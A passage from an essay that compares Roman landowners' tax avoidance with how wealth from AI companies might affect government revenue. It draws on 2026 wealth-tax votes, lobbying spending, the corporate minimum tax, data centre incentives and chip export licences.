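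These figures are close to Long's one-year threshold of 52%, but she uses a different measure of the labour share, which stood at 57% in 2023. The official measure covers businesses outside farming. A third measure compares employees' pay and benefits with all the income the economy generates. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and this may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which it is below half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Workers have not necessarily become poorer, because their share also falls when profits grow faster than pay.

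AI cannot explain most of this decline, which began long before companies used it widely. In November, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, although he saw signs that it was replacing some younger and less experienced ones. He thinks much depends on competition, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If many companies sell similar AI, it could become cheap and its benefits spread widely. If a handful of companies win, more income will flow to their owners.

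So the labour share is falling, but not yet in the way Korinek and Lockwood describe. If it fell another 0.4 points a year, the official measure would be about 49% by 2036, which governments could manage with ordinary tax changes. A much faster fall, together with rising unemployment, would be evidence that AI was replacing many workers. That has not happened, and in early December International Business Times reported that new unemployment claims had dropped to their lowest level in decades.

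### Will tax law follow the money?

A falling labour share reduces government revenue only if the government taxes wages more heavily than the income that replaces them. Suppose American governments collect 30 cents from each extra dollar of wages and 15 cents from each extra dollar of profit. The American economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so they would lose about $50 billion a year if one percentage point of that shifted from wages to profits.

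Weinzierl offers some encouragement from history. Governments created the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax in the early twentieth, larger estate and wealth taxes in mid-century and value-added taxes later on. He regards each as a response to a major economic change, though sometimes a late one. On this view, tax law eventually follows the tax base, and AI may lead to another such invention.

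Recent American experience is less encouraging. In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026), the economist Dean Baker reports that after-tax profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, a difference he puts at $2.1 trillion a year. A government that wanted to tax income where it was growing would have raised taxes on profits over this period, but Congress cut the federal rate sharply in 2017. That cut directly caused some of the rise in after-tax profits.

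This supports Krugman's view that concentrated wealth can keep taxes on capital low. It is not conclusive, because Congress also wanted to attract investment, and many economists with no stake in the matter prefer low taxes on capital. But it weakens the hope that legislatures will react in time. Every year in which profits outgrow wages makes tax reform more necessary and gives the people who would pay for it more money to oppose it. That is a good reason to follow Korinek and Lockwood's advice to build better consumption taxes and ways of identifying rents before tax revenue from wages runs short.

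### Do rulers still need citizens?

For now, governments clearly depend on ordinary citizens. American workers provide most federal revenue, and politicians still have to win elections. A backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Reuters. Voters could presumably also punish a government for neglecting people whom AI has put out of work.

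Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these voters also work and pay taxes, so the election cannot show how much their votes would count if the government needed neither their work nor their taxes. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a rough way to tell when that point is near. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, about twice the American share. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

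By this measure, the United States is a long way from depending on AI companies. Norway shows that a democracy can draw nearly a third of its revenue from one industry and still treat its citizens well. Nobody knows whether that would hold at 75%, since Saudi Arabia was never a democracy. A democratic government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would have less control over its source of income than Norway has over its oil, because the companies could threaten to leave, while the oil stays under Norwegian waters.

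## Roman mechanisms that could recur with AI wealth

A company that threatens to leave is using one of several methods that historians attribute to Roman landowners. The great families also held high office, delayed payment, left neighbours to make up the shortfall and collected taxes that the state depended on. All five methods may have counterparts among AI owners. In autumn 2026, California, France and Hungary each decided whether to tax great fortunes, and their decisions provided new evidence on several of these methods.

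### Influence over tax law and enforcement

By the fifth century, great Roman families held almost all the high offices that supervised tax collection. AI owners rarely hold such offices, so they mostly pay to influence the people who do.

In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other backers launched the network Leading the Future with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It runs super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state AI laws.

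A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

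The money won few races. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on one Democratic primary in New York, for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Bores lost to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate, who lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

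This spending was also mainly about regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs supported by leaders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them, and it does not list tax among their aims.

Lobbying is growing faster, from a lower base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). One campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Public First's $80 million appears to contradict. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's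 Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's donations to Donald Trump's inauguration won it influence over policy. However, the group campaigns for limits on political money, and Trump may already have agreed with the companies before they donated.

AI owners directly fought a wealth tax in California. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of everyone in the state worth more than $1 billion. The healthcare workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, and it lost 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt were among the large donors, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

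On the same day, voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Only another ballot measure can undo it. Supporters advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, but *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires provided most of the money, about $159 million. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expects the measure to make future tax increases harder and perhaps to reduce revenue, by an amount that is difficult to estimate.

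The people who funded the campaign against Proposition 40 spent less than 0.4% of the $100 billion at stake, so it was worth the money if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by 0.4 percentage points. A Californian with a fortune the size of Brin's would have owed about $11 billion, and could have expected to gain from paying for the entire campaign alone if it lowered that chance by 3.5 percentage points. A billionaire with this much at stake has good reason to pay for a campaign that also benefits others, whereas Roman landowners had little reason to pay for an army that mostly protected other people.

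Whether the money changed the result is less clear. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax early, and Planned Parenthood's California branch and the state's largest teachers' union argued that a one-time tax would not fix the budget. With those opponents, the measure might have lost even without the spending against it. But opponents outspent supporters ten to one, and the tax lost by less than six points. In Washington State, where both sides spent far less, voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million.

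Elon Musk came closer than any other AI owner to the Roman pattern, because he briefly had a say over the tax collectors. After spending more than $290 million on the 2024 elections, he became the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, which pushed federal agencies to cut staff in early 2025. By mid-2025 the Internal Revenue Service had lost about a quarter of its workforce, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the agency. Losing auditors probably helps people with complicated finances most, because they are the most expensive to audit. But the cuts affected most of the government, and there is no good evidence that Musk was trying to protect his own fortune.

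If money had little influence over tax law, opponents' spending would not affect whether measures to tax great fortunes passed. Spending seemed to make little difference in the congressional races, but it did seem to matter in California. The union has promised to try again in 2028, and a win against similar spending would be strong evidence that owners cannot simply buy the outcome.

### Delay that becomes exemption

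Roman emperors sometimes cancelled the arrears of owners who could hold off the tax collector. American owners can keep their shares until they die, and nobody then pays income tax on the gain. The results are similar, but the Roman owners already owed the tax, whereas a founder who hasn't sold any shares doesn't owe it yet.

Profits that American companies kept abroad are a closer match. Until 2018, a company usually owed the 35% federal tax on foreign profits only when it brought them home. In 2004 Congress let companies bring them home at 5.25% for a limited time, and about 840 companies returned $312 billion at that rate. Companies then kept accumulating profits abroad, and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the total had reached about $2.6 trillion by 2015. In 2017 Congress taxed all the accumulated profits, whether or not companies brought them home, at 15.5% for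 cash and 8% for other assets.

Apple had about $252 billion in cash abroad at the time. At 35%, the tax would have been up to $88 billion before credits for foreign taxes. At 15.5%, it was $39 billion, close to the $38 billion Apple announced it would pay. A competitor that had brought its profits home every year would have paid the full rate, like the Roman neighbour who paid on time. The 2004 law gave every finance director a good reason to expect a second discount, though it does not explain all of the build-up, because foreign profits also grew as the companies did.

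Congress had a respectable motive, much as Majorian did when he cancelled arrears he thought nobody could collect. A government that accepts less than it is owed may still collect more than it would by holding out. But taxpayers later delay payment because they expect another bargain.

For individuals, the best evidence comes from sales and estates. Founders like Page and Brin seldom sell, and estate tax takes only a small part of the largest fortunes. Records of large sales in old age or larger estate tax bills would be evidence against the mechanism, because they would suggest that owners were only postponing their taxes. A law that taxed gains at death would largely end the mechanism. California has moved the other way with Proposition 42, which rules out the kind of state tax that could reach a fortune before its owner sells.

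### A burden moved to people with less influence

In a Roman district that owed a fixed total, any discount for a large landowner increased his neighbours' bills. Modern governments do not set such totals. If they fail to collect from one group, they can tax another, cut services or borrow, so the people who lose out may never connect their loss with the tax that others didn't pay.

California voters, for example, refused to tax billionaires' assets but made permanent a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000, with the money going to education. The two votes, which Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) call mixed signals in *Tax the rich — sometimes*, affect different people. A surgeon with a salary of $500,000 pays the higher rate every year, while a founder who takes a small salary and sells none of their $20 billion in shares pays nothing extra.

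Other states chose the same kind of tax in 2026. Washington's 9.9% rate costs a household with an income of $3 million about $198,000 a year. Colorado voters adopted an 8.4% rate on income above $1 million, and legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on incomes of that size, as ABC News reports. These taxes fall mainly on rich people who earn high salaries or sell their assets. The surgeon is a little like a Roman city councillor, who was wealthy by local standards but had much less influence than a senator.

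Balkir and colleagues' finding that the highest-paid workers face much higher tax rates than the richest 400 Americans fits this pattern. Critics of the study argue that the gap is smaller, and a lower rate for one group does not prove that another group's taxes rose to compensate. To show that, we would need to see a legislature raise taxes on wages or spending because revenue from owners had fallen short. California may be an example. The union wanted Proposition 40's revenue to replace healthcare money lost through a recent federal law, and patients or other taxpayers will now have to cover at least some of the loss.

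There is much less evidence that ordinary taxpayers are withdrawing their consent to be taxed. Salvian described poor farmers who gave up their land or lived among barbarians to escape the tax collector. The IRS estimates that Americans paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, close to the level of earlier decades.

People are clearly angry about AI. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. But opponents mostly cited the environment or their quality of life, and few seem to have been thinking about who pays tax. Voters who approve new income taxes have not given up on taxation either. The Roman comparison would become much stronger if wage earners started paying less of what they owed and told researchers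 they resented the tax advantages of the rich. If tax compliance stays near 85% while owners' tax rates keep falling, this part of the comparison is wrong.

### Dependence on the people to be taxed

Roman landlords collected their tenants' taxes, so an emperor who quarrelled with them risked losing revenue that he could not easily collect himself. Modern governments do not need AI owners to collect taxes, but they do buy AI from those owners' companies for defence and administration, and a government may hesitate to tax a supplier it cannot replace.

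In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The next month the Army combined 75 existing contracts into one agreement, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, with Palantir, which builds AI platforms for companies and government agencies. For office work, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Suppliers sometimes charge this little because they expect customers to find it hard to leave, though the publicity may have been enough to justify the price.

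A dispute in early 2026 tested how far the government depended on one of these companies. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

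The government and Anthropic each had some power over the other. Trump gave the military six months to phase out the models, presumably because it could not replace them immediately. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of his order, and Anthropic had to ask a court for protection. A Roman emperor who expelled a great landlord's agents had no other landlord ready to collect from the same tenants. As POGO points out, decisions about contracts and regulatory approvals can also affect a company's fortunes, so the company has reason to fear a quarrel too.

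The dispute had nothing to do with tax. No published contract or dispute shows a supplier winning a fiscal concession because a government needed its AI. AI companies did gain from the tax law of July 2025, which again let them immediately deduct spending on equipment and domestic research. But Congress gave that deduction to all kinds of businesses, and manufacturers had lobbied for it long before federal agencies bought much AI.

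Such a concession would be easy to recognise. A defence minister might argue against a tax because it would weaken an essential supplier, or a contract might promise tax relief. Governments can make such concessions less likely by buying from several companies or running models with freely available weights on their own computers. If they do so and keep taxing their suppliers normally, their dependence will have had no fiscal effect.

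### Leaving, or threatening to leave

Gallic landowners could not move their estates, so they made agreements with the new kings when the Roman army failed. AI owners can relocate, and even threatening to leave can influence a vote.

In California, opponents warned that Proposition 40 would drive billionaires out of the state. The tax would have applied to any billionaire living there on 1 January 2026, so leaving after that date would not have avoided it. The more serious worry was that billionaires would leave for fear of another such tax and stop paying state income tax, which comes to about $3.2 billion a year. The $100 billion that Proposition 40 might have raised equals about 31 years of those payments. Even if every billionaire had left, the state would have been ahead for decades, unless their incomes were growing fast or their companies followed them. The $100 billion was uncertain,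 because some billionaires could have moved before the cut-off date and others would have disputed valuations.

In France, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that anyone worth more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with €1 billion who already pays €5 million would owe another €15 million. The National Assembly approved the tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it that June, and the Assembly voted it down in October. The Assembly rejected it again on 16 October 2026 and also refused to restore France's old wealth tax, according to Boursorama's *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman* (2026). The Senate's right-wing and centrist majority rejected the tax again in November, according to Jacquot's *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman* (2026).

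Founders of AI companies were prominent in the French debate. Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI company Mistral, objected that he could not pay a yearly tax on shares he had not sold. A founder with €1 billion in shares that pay no dividend would have to find €20 million a year. Zucman replied that the state could accept shares as payment, which would solve the cash problem but gradually make the government a part-owner. It is unclear how much the fear of departures influenced legislators. *Rejet historique à l'Assemblée* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that on 4 November the Assembly also rejected the whole revenue part of the 2027 budget, by 458 votes to none.

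Hungary's parliament adopted a wealth tax on 24 November by 134 votes to 49 (Ancsy, *Egymilliárd forint felett vagyonadót kell fizetni jövőre*, 2026). Hungarians will pay 1% a year on net wealth above 1 billion forints, about $3.1 million, and 1.5% on wealth above 100 billion. The tax covers company stakes and assets held abroad. The economy minister defended it despite objections from business (Euronews, *Hungarian minister backs wealth tax despite business concerns*, 2026).

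The Hungarian government expects its wealth tax to raise 200 billion forints a year from about 15,000 people, according to Bódog (2026), in *Elfogadták a még a Tiszán belül is vitatott vagyonadóról szóló törvényt*. That is an average of about $41,000 each, so most of them are far poorer than the owners of large AI companies. The first payments are due by 31 August 2027. If the government collects the expected amount and few people leave, that will be good evidence that threats to leave over a wealth tax are often empty, but weaker evidence of what a founder with $200 billion would do.

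Companies won a clearer victory over the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. If a company paid 5% in a tax haven, its home country could collect the other 10%, and if the home country did not, other countries where the company operated could. The United States never adopted these rules. In June 2025, after Congress threatened a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from both top-up taxes, and in January 2026 the wider group of countries accepted a version of that deal. A country can still impose its own 15% minimum on profits that American companies earn there.

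At about the same time, in June 2025, Canada withdrew its tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with the United States. The US government won these concessions for the companies without their having to leave any country, much as a Roman patron kept other people's tax collectors away from the farmers under his protection.

Research on migration by the rich gives mixed results. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues used American tax returns to follow people with incomes above $1 million. Each year 2.4% of them moved to another state, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. Rich people often have spouses, children in school and businesses that depend on local contacts, which can make moving harder.

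Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu studied California's 2012 tax increase, which raised rates on high incomes by up to 3 percentage points. An extra 0.8% of the people in the new top bracket left the state the following year. California lost more revenue from those who stayed but reported less income. Together, the two responses reduced the expected extra revenue by about 61% within two years. Counting only the people who leave can therefore badly understate how much of the expected revenue a government loses.

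Billionaires seem to be more mobile than millionaires. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson followed members of the Forbes 400 after 2001, when a change in federal law made some states' estate taxes an extra cost. By 2010, 21% of those who had lived in a state with an estate tax had moved to one without, while about 1% had moved in the other direction. Even so, Moretti and Wilson calculated that most states would gain more from taxing billionaires' estates than they would lose in income tax from those who left.

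When a few people owe much of a tax, a government can lose a lot of revenue if just one of them leaves. Jeff Bezos announced in November 2023 that he was moving from Washington State to Florida, less than two years after Washington introduced a 7% tax on large capital gains. Early in 2024 he sold Amazon shares worth about $8.5 billion, on which he would have owed Washington almost $600 million. The tax raised only about $800 million in its first year. Bezos said he was moving because his parents live in Miami and his space company operates in Florida, and he may well have moved even without the tax.

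Federal taxes are much harder to escape by moving. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it taxes the unrealised gains of wealthy people who give up their citizenship. The threat to move is therefore a real concern for California or France, but fairly weak against the US federal government.

### Which mechanisms have the best evidence?

The table ranks the five mechanisms by how strong the modern evidence is that they reduce revenue or shift the tax burden. The last column shows whether the Roman precedent for each depends on the disputed claim that rich landowners avoided tax.

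| Rank | Mechanism | Best modern evidence | Main weakness | Does the Roman precedent need the disputed claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delay that becomes exemption | Tax law, share sales and estate records | A future law could still tax the gains | Partly |
| 2 | Influence over tax law | The campaign in California | The tax might have lost anyway | Partly |
| 3 | Leaving or threatening to leave | Exemptions for American companies; billionaires' moves after 2001 | Most rich people stay | No |
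| 4 | Moving the burden | Income taxes that miss unsold shares | No sign of lost consent | Yes |
| 5 | Dependence on those to be taxed | Defence contracts and the Anthropic dispute | No known fiscal concession | No |

Delay ranks first because the law allows it and records show that the richest owners use it, so nobody has to guess at their motives. Influence narrowly ranks second because California's voters rejected a tax and banned similar ones after owners spent heavily on each campaign. The exemption for American companies ranks third. It is just as well documented, but it owed more to Washington's bargaining power than to any company's threat to move.

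The five modern cases don't depend on Roman history, but some have better Roman precedents than others. Emperors cancelled tax arrears and noblemen held the highest offices, but historians dispute whether the richest families used these advantages to pay much less than their neighbours. Landlords collected their tenants' taxes whether or not they paid their own, as the Apions' accounts suggest, and Gallic landowners made terms with Gothic kings regardless of what they had paid to Rome. The precedent for the shifted burden, however, depends entirely on how that dispute is resolved. If western senators paid their full share, their neighbours had nothing extra to cover, and California's treatment of surgeons and founders would have no Roman parallel.

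## Where the comparison with Rome fails

The Vandals took the richest African provinces by force, and no tax law could have saved that revenue for Valentinian III. AI owners do not conquer territory, so when an American founder pays little tax on a growing fortune, the company and its customers remain within reach of a working government, and a legislature with enough votes could tax them next year. In this respect a modern state is much safer than the western Empire was.

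Much of the lost Roman revenue also disappeared instead of passing to someone else. *Rome* (2022), an essay on the history blog ACOUP, describes the states that followed the western Empire as weaker and more fragmented, with "vastly reduced state capacity". A king who took over a Gallic city could seldom tax it as an emperor had. Money that moves from wages to AI profits, by contrast, still exists, and a government can still find it to tax.

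A gradual loss of revenue is easier to reverse than a conquest, but it is also easier to ignore. Valentinian began to withdraw tax exemptions three months after Carthage fell. Congress, by contrast, cut the tax on company profits in 2017, while workers' share of income was in a long decline.

### Land, software and data centres

A Roman surveyor could assess a farm for tax by walking around it and counting its vines. But much of an AI company's value lies in software and legal rights, which the company can move to another country by filing paperwork.

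Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of $10 billion from customers in a country that taxes profits at 25%. If it owns its software there, it owes $2.5 billion. If it transfers the software to a subsidiary in a country with no such tax, and the subsidiary charges it $8 billion a year to use the software, only $2 billion of profit remains in the first country. The tax there falls to $500 million, even though no programmer, chip or customer has moved. Tax officials can challenge a fee that unrelated companies would not have agreed to, but a comparable price for a unique AI model is hard to find.

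ITEP, a research group that favours higher taxes on companies, found signs of such transfers in tax data for 2022. In 11 likely tax havens, American corporations reported profits of more than $600,000 per employee there. In 11 likely havens, not necessarily the same ones, one year's profits exceeded the value of all the tangible assets the companies reported.

The 15% global minimum tax would add $1.2 billion to the tax bill in the example. But American-owned groups are exempt from such top-ups, under a deal that the OECD's secretary-general said "protects tax bases", according to Fortune (2026).

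Software can also move towards a large country. Bloomberg Tax's *Bringing It Home* (2026) reports that several American multinationals plan to bring intellectual property back to the United States. They are attracted by a larger deduction for export income, the exemption from the global minimum tax and a 21% tax rate. The United States will gain something to tax partly because it has agreed to tax it lightly.

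Data centres are much more like Roman land, because their size and large power connections make them impossible to hide. Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that Loudoun County, near Washington, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year, about $3,000 per resident.

Even so, some states have chosen to tax data centres lightly. In 2026 Virginia approved the first statewide American tax on their electricity use but kept a billion-dollar tax incentive for them (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Georgia, Virginia and Texas each report losing at least $1 billion a year to such incentives, and 14 states do not disclose the cost, according to a watchdog group's study covered by News From The States. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion,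 and the state has now suspended it (Seattle DJC, 2026, *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers*).

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling these exemptions subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood's case against taxing companies' production equipment supports that view. But even a sound principle does not justify a forecast that was wrong by a factor of nearly 12, or the failure of 14 states to publish the cost.

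Data centres are a more secure tax base than software but a less secure one than farmland. A company cannot easily move a data centre once it has built one, but it can invite states to compete for the project beforehand, whereas Roman governors did not have to bid for wheat fields. The company can also choose a new location whenever it replaces the chips, which become outdated within several years.

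### What tax officials can find out

Justinian could not discover who was keeping Egypt's taxes. A modern tax office has a better chance, because employers and banks report what they pay other people. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites American figures that put the evasion rate for personal income tax at 56% for income with little or no such reporting and under 5% for income with a lot of it.

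They explain the difference by the number of people who know a firm's real accounts. An employer and its staff could agree to report lower pay and share the tax they saved. But any one of them could reveal the true records by accident, after a quarrel or in return for a reward. Suppose each informed employee has a 1% chance of revealing them in a given year.

| Employees who know the real accounts | Chance that at least one reveals them in a year |
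|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A large firm therefore has good reason to report honestly even if audits are rare and fines are low. Kleven and colleagues also traced tax revenue in 14 rich countries, where it was typically below 10% of GDP until about a century ago and then rose to between 35% and 50%. The whole increase came from taxes that rely on this kind of information.

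Governments have extended the method to foreign bank accounts. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which countries agreed on in 2014, banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents, and tax offices exchange the details every year. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026) reports that this may have closed up to 70% of the gap in Danish tax revenue caused by wealth hidden abroad. Denmark may be an unusually good case, because banks elsewhere often fail to identify the people behind shell companies. Even in Denmark and Great Britain, officials could match owners to only about 60% of the companies that merely hold investments.

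The United States, the world's largest financial centre, is also outside the system. It receives information about Americans' foreign accounts under its own law but sends less in return. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) reports that American banks do not have to identify the real owners behind accounts that companies hold. It also reports that people still keep about 7% of the world's household financial wealth offshore, much as in 2001. But tax offices can now see more of it.

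AI might weaken the protection that many witnesses provide, although Kleven and colleagues do not discuss this. If AI systems kept a company's books, perhaps only ten people, instead of 500, would know the real figures. On the numbers above, the yearly chance of exposure would then drop from 99% to 10%. But auditors, lenders and customers would still have their own records, and a tax office could demand the AI systems' logs.

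A modern state has better information than Rome had, which makes it much less vulnerable to fraud. This information helps less in taxing the richest AI owners, because governments already know how many shares they hold, and founders who postpone tax by not selling are usually obeying the law.

### Licences to sell

The American government can also decide who may buy an AI company's products, and it uses this power most actively on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Data centres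 already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule still covers a chip after someone resells it or builds it into a foreign machine.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that the rule closes a gap that let a Chinese company rent chips in a third country even though it could not import them.

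Licences can raise money too. The government now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers for 25% of the proceeds. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told lawmakers that President Trump asked for 50% and that he himself suggested 15% before accepting 25%. Huang said Nvidia would pay the same share on its more advanced Blackwell chips if the government asked. Trump has also said he has considered having the government take a stake in the company.

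Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion, or about 0.5% of federal revenue. Actual receipts have probably been far smaller. In July a commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 chips.

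Roman emperors also banned the sale of weapons to barbarians, but senators who lived on rents had little to fear from that. A chip company that loses its licence can lose a whole market, so the modern state has more power over some AI owners than Rome had over those senators.

The power has weaknesses, though. Huang says he negotiated the government's share down from half to a quarter, which would save Nvidia $25 billion a year on sales of $100 billion. Few taxpayers can negotiate their rate with a president. Earning money from exports also gives a government a reason to approve ones it would otherwise refuse. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected to an earlier deal of this kind because "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue".

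The policy has also changed often. In 2025 the administration banned a weaker Nvidia chip and then allowed it. In January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, it began reviewing licence applications for chips like the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November it tightened the rules on remote access.

Export controls on chips are hard to enforce because the chips are small and valuable. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that a Singapore-based company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The November rule also removed the export category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government therefore has more control over companies that make hardware than over those whose main asset is a model.

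### Borrowing and money

Roman emperors could not borrow to get through a bad year. *Debasement and decline* summarises the familiar account, in which manipulating the coinage never kept up with their spending. In fiscal year 2020, during the pandemic, the US federal government collected about $3.4 trillion and borrowed almost as much again. A modern state that can borrow on this scale is far safer from a sudden shock than Rome was.

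Borrowing helps less against a slow decline in revenue. Suppose a government spends 24% of output each year, before interest, but collects only 20%. If the interest rate equals the growth rate, its debt as a share of output rises by 4 percentage points a year, or 40 in a decade. If growth is two points higher than the interest rate, the debt eventually levels off at about twice yearly output. If growth is two points lower, the debt share rises faster every year. AI could push the result either way, because it might speed up growth but also raise interest rates as companies compete with governments for savings.

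It also matters who lends the money, because a state that cannot tax its richest citizens may borrow from them and end up paying them interest. A government that borrows $10 billion from an owner at 4%, instead of taxing the owner that amount, owes $400 million a year in interest and still has to repay the loan.

A country with its own currency can always create the money to pay its debts, but creating too much causes inflation. Inflation works like a tax on cash, bonds and any wages that lag behind prices. Shareholders are better protected because companies can raise their prices too. Printing money would therefore be a poor way to make AI owners contribute. Some governments also don't have this option. California cannot issue dollars, and France shares the euro with other countries.

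### A tax base that can shrink without avoidance

A Roman farm owed the same land tax whether its owner worked the land or lived in Rome on the rent, and even if the landlord took more of the harvest and left the tenant less. Revenue fell when people avoided the tax or left the land, or when an enemy took or ruined it. The closest Roman parallel to a shrinking tax base is probably Autun, whose assessment Constantine had to cut.

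Modern states tax wages more heavily than profits, so their revenue does depend on how income is divided between labour and capital. In the invented economy below, the government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income.

| | Output | Labour income | Capital income | Revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 24% |
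| Labour's share falls to 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 9 + 10.5 = 19.5 | 19.5% |
| The same fall, but output doubles | 200 | 60 | 140 | 18 + 21 = 39 | 19.5% |

In the second case the government loses almost a fifth of its revenue because income has moved to where the tax rate is lower, even though nobody in the example hides income or asks for a favour. Output would have to grow by 23% to bring revenue back to 24.

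In the third case, revenue rises by more than 60%. The amount matters because many of the government's costs do not grow with the economy. It still owes the same sum on old bonds, and it could buy many more ships or vaccines. If a fiscal crisis means the state cannot pay its soldiers, this government is further from one than before.

But the share matters too, because public services often become more expensive as the rest of the economy grows. One explanation, which Kleven and colleagues review, is Baumol's cost disease. Productivity rises faster in private companies than in schools and hospitals, which must still match private pay. In the third case total wages have not risen, so pay might not cause this problem. AI could also make public services cheaper. Land and electricity are more likely to become expensive, because the government would be bidding against much richer companies.

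The share also affects how powerful the government is compared with the owners. At the start, the owners keep 34 after tax and the government collects 24. After output doubles, the owners keep 119 and the government collects 39. Government revenue has fallen from about 70% of the owners' after-tax income to about 33%, so the owners could outspend the government far more easily on lobbying, research or security. Citizens may also judge their own position by what others have.

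Raising the tax on capital income from 15% to about 21.4% would restore revenue to 24% of output, whether or not the economy had grown. That is still well below the rate on wages in the example. But this assumes that the higher rate does not reduce investment or drive profits abroad, and that companies actually pay it. Korinek and Lockwood note that when a company can deduct its interest payments and also write off equipment faster than it wears out, the tax on a new investment paid for with debt can be negative, so a government might be subsidising the kind of income it was relying on for revenue.

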